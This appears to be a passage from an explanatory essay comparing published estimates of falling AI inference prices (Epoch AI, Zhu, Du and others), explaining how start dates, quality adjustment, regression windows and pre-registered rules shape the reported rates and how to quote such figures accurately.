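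*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a price decline of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and looking only at models that anyone can download. That figure measures research progress, so quoting it as the whole price decline would understate how much cheaper AI has become for customers. The estimate for GPQA Diamond is 3.22-fold, with a wide 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

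A writer could even use *The Price of Progress* to claim that AI is getting more expensive, because the cost of running the best available models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. This can be true while last year's performance gets cheaper, because the newest models use more computing power.

List prices have fallen more slowly still. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Over roughly six years, that is about 2.9-fold a year, though the total sounds faster than 200-fold. Prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6-fold a year).

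### Price per task and a rule fixed in advance

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a University of Oxford study, measures prices across the whole market instead of the price of the cheapest suitable model. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from February 2024 to August 2026, estimated each model's quality from benchmark scores, and calculated how much prices changed from month to month at constant quality.

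The quality-adjusted price per token fell by 52% a year, or about 2.1-fold, from January 2025 to August 2026. Without the quality adjustment, the price of the same models fell by only 9% a year, because better models tend to be released at the old prices. When Zhu left out six older benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated quality-adjusted fall shrank to about 21% a year.

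Zhu also estimated the price per completed task by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens a model uses on a benchmark task. The price per task matters more to buyers because reasoning models use many tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that harder tasks also often need more steps. The price of a job can therefore rise while tokens get cheaper.

Whether this price rose or fell depended on how many months Zhu included in each regression. Zhu fits a regression to a window of consecutive months, keeps the change in the last month, moves the window forward by a month and chains the changes together. The price per task rose 63% a year with a 7-month window but fell 60% a year with a 13-month window.

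The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. A 13-month window uses up 12 months of data before it produces its first change, so that result covers March to August 2026. The 7-month result covers September 2025 to August 2026. If the price per task rose during the winter and fell afterwards, which is possible, both signs would be right for their periods.

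Zhu used the longest window that left at least 12 monthly values common to the per-token and per-task series. The 13-month window produced only five monthly changes in the price per task, so this rule selected the 7-month window regardless of the result's sign. Without a rule, Zhu could have looked at both results and reported the more striking one. Zhu also published the 13-month result and publicly filed the broader analysis plan before running any estimates, so readers could check the paper against the plan.

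A rule like this prevents an author from choosing an analysis by its result, but it can't make the chosen analysis accurate. The 95% interval for the 7-month result ran from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise. That range includes no change, so the direction of the trend is unknown. A rule also helps only if the author follows it. Zhu lists three changes to the registered plan and reports deciding on each before running the estimates it affected.

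Zhu's tables also give the trend in price per token for three window lengths, with and without an adjustment for differences between providers. The price falls by 34% to 53% a year across these six analyses, and a reader could plot the six estimates as a small specification curve. Leaving out the six older benchmarks changes the result more than the choice of window length or adjustment does.

### Selection or a different quantity

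The published rates run from 200-fold a year to less than 2-fold, but cherry-picking accounts for only part of that spread.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2024 | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | 200-fold |
| Epoch AI, all data | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed level of benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
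| Zhu | Tokens across the whole market, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
| Du | Tokens from economy and mid-tier models, at list price | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

The difference between 200-fold and 50-fold comes from the start date alone. The gap between 50-fold and the 5- to 10-fold range probably comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks, performance levels, models and dates, since both studies measure the cost of reaching a fixed score. A reader can't tell from the published rates how much each choice contributes.

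Du and Zhu measure something different from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's rate applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's averages over everything on sale, including expensive models whose prices hardly move. The two also cover mostly different years. The gap between Epoch AI's 50-fold figure and Zhu's 2.1-fold figure is therefore not evidence that Epoch AI exaggerated or that Zhu missed most of the decline.

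Epoch AI has since described its original result more cautiously. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes the result as a more than tenfold fall in the price per token between April 2023 and March 2025, and leaves out the 200-fold figure.

The strongest claim that both studies of fixed scores support is "Up to 2025, the price of matching a given benchmark score fell at least fivefold a year, for customers who switched to the cheapest suitable model. In 2024 some levels of performance got cheaper much faster." At fivefold a year, the $1,000 job would cost $200 next year and $40 the year after. The claim leaves out the cost of completed tasks because Zhu's results don't establish whether that cost is rising or falling.

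A writer can quote the 200-fold figure accurately by stating what it covers: "In data limited to prices from January 2024 to February 2025, the median of Epoch AI's series fell 200-fold a year." A reader can then see that the period is short and that other series fell at different rates.

### When the other figures are missing

This check was possible because Epoch AI published its prices and methods. Many claims give only one percentile and one pair of dates, with no data. If the other figures aren't available, the reader can conclude that the broader claim is unverified, but not that it is false. A company that publishes only its 99.9th percentile may have a median that rose just as fast. It may have left the median out to save space, to follow a confidentiality rule, or because nobody asked for it.

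The reported number can still support a narrower claim. "The longest runs nearly doubled" can be accurate even if nobody outside the company knows what happened to typical runs. A reader can repeat the narrow claim, keeping the label "longest runs", and ask the author for the median, the full series or the results from another start date. If the author refuses, the broader claim remains unverified, and it deserves less weight the more easily the author could have produced the missing figure.

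The same applies to claims that progress has stopped. A critic who publishes only a flat median, or a flat stretch of seven months, has not shown that the top of the distribution or the longer trend was flat. A reader who rejects an optimistic claim for lack of data but accepts a pessimistic one with the same gaps is also cherry-picking.
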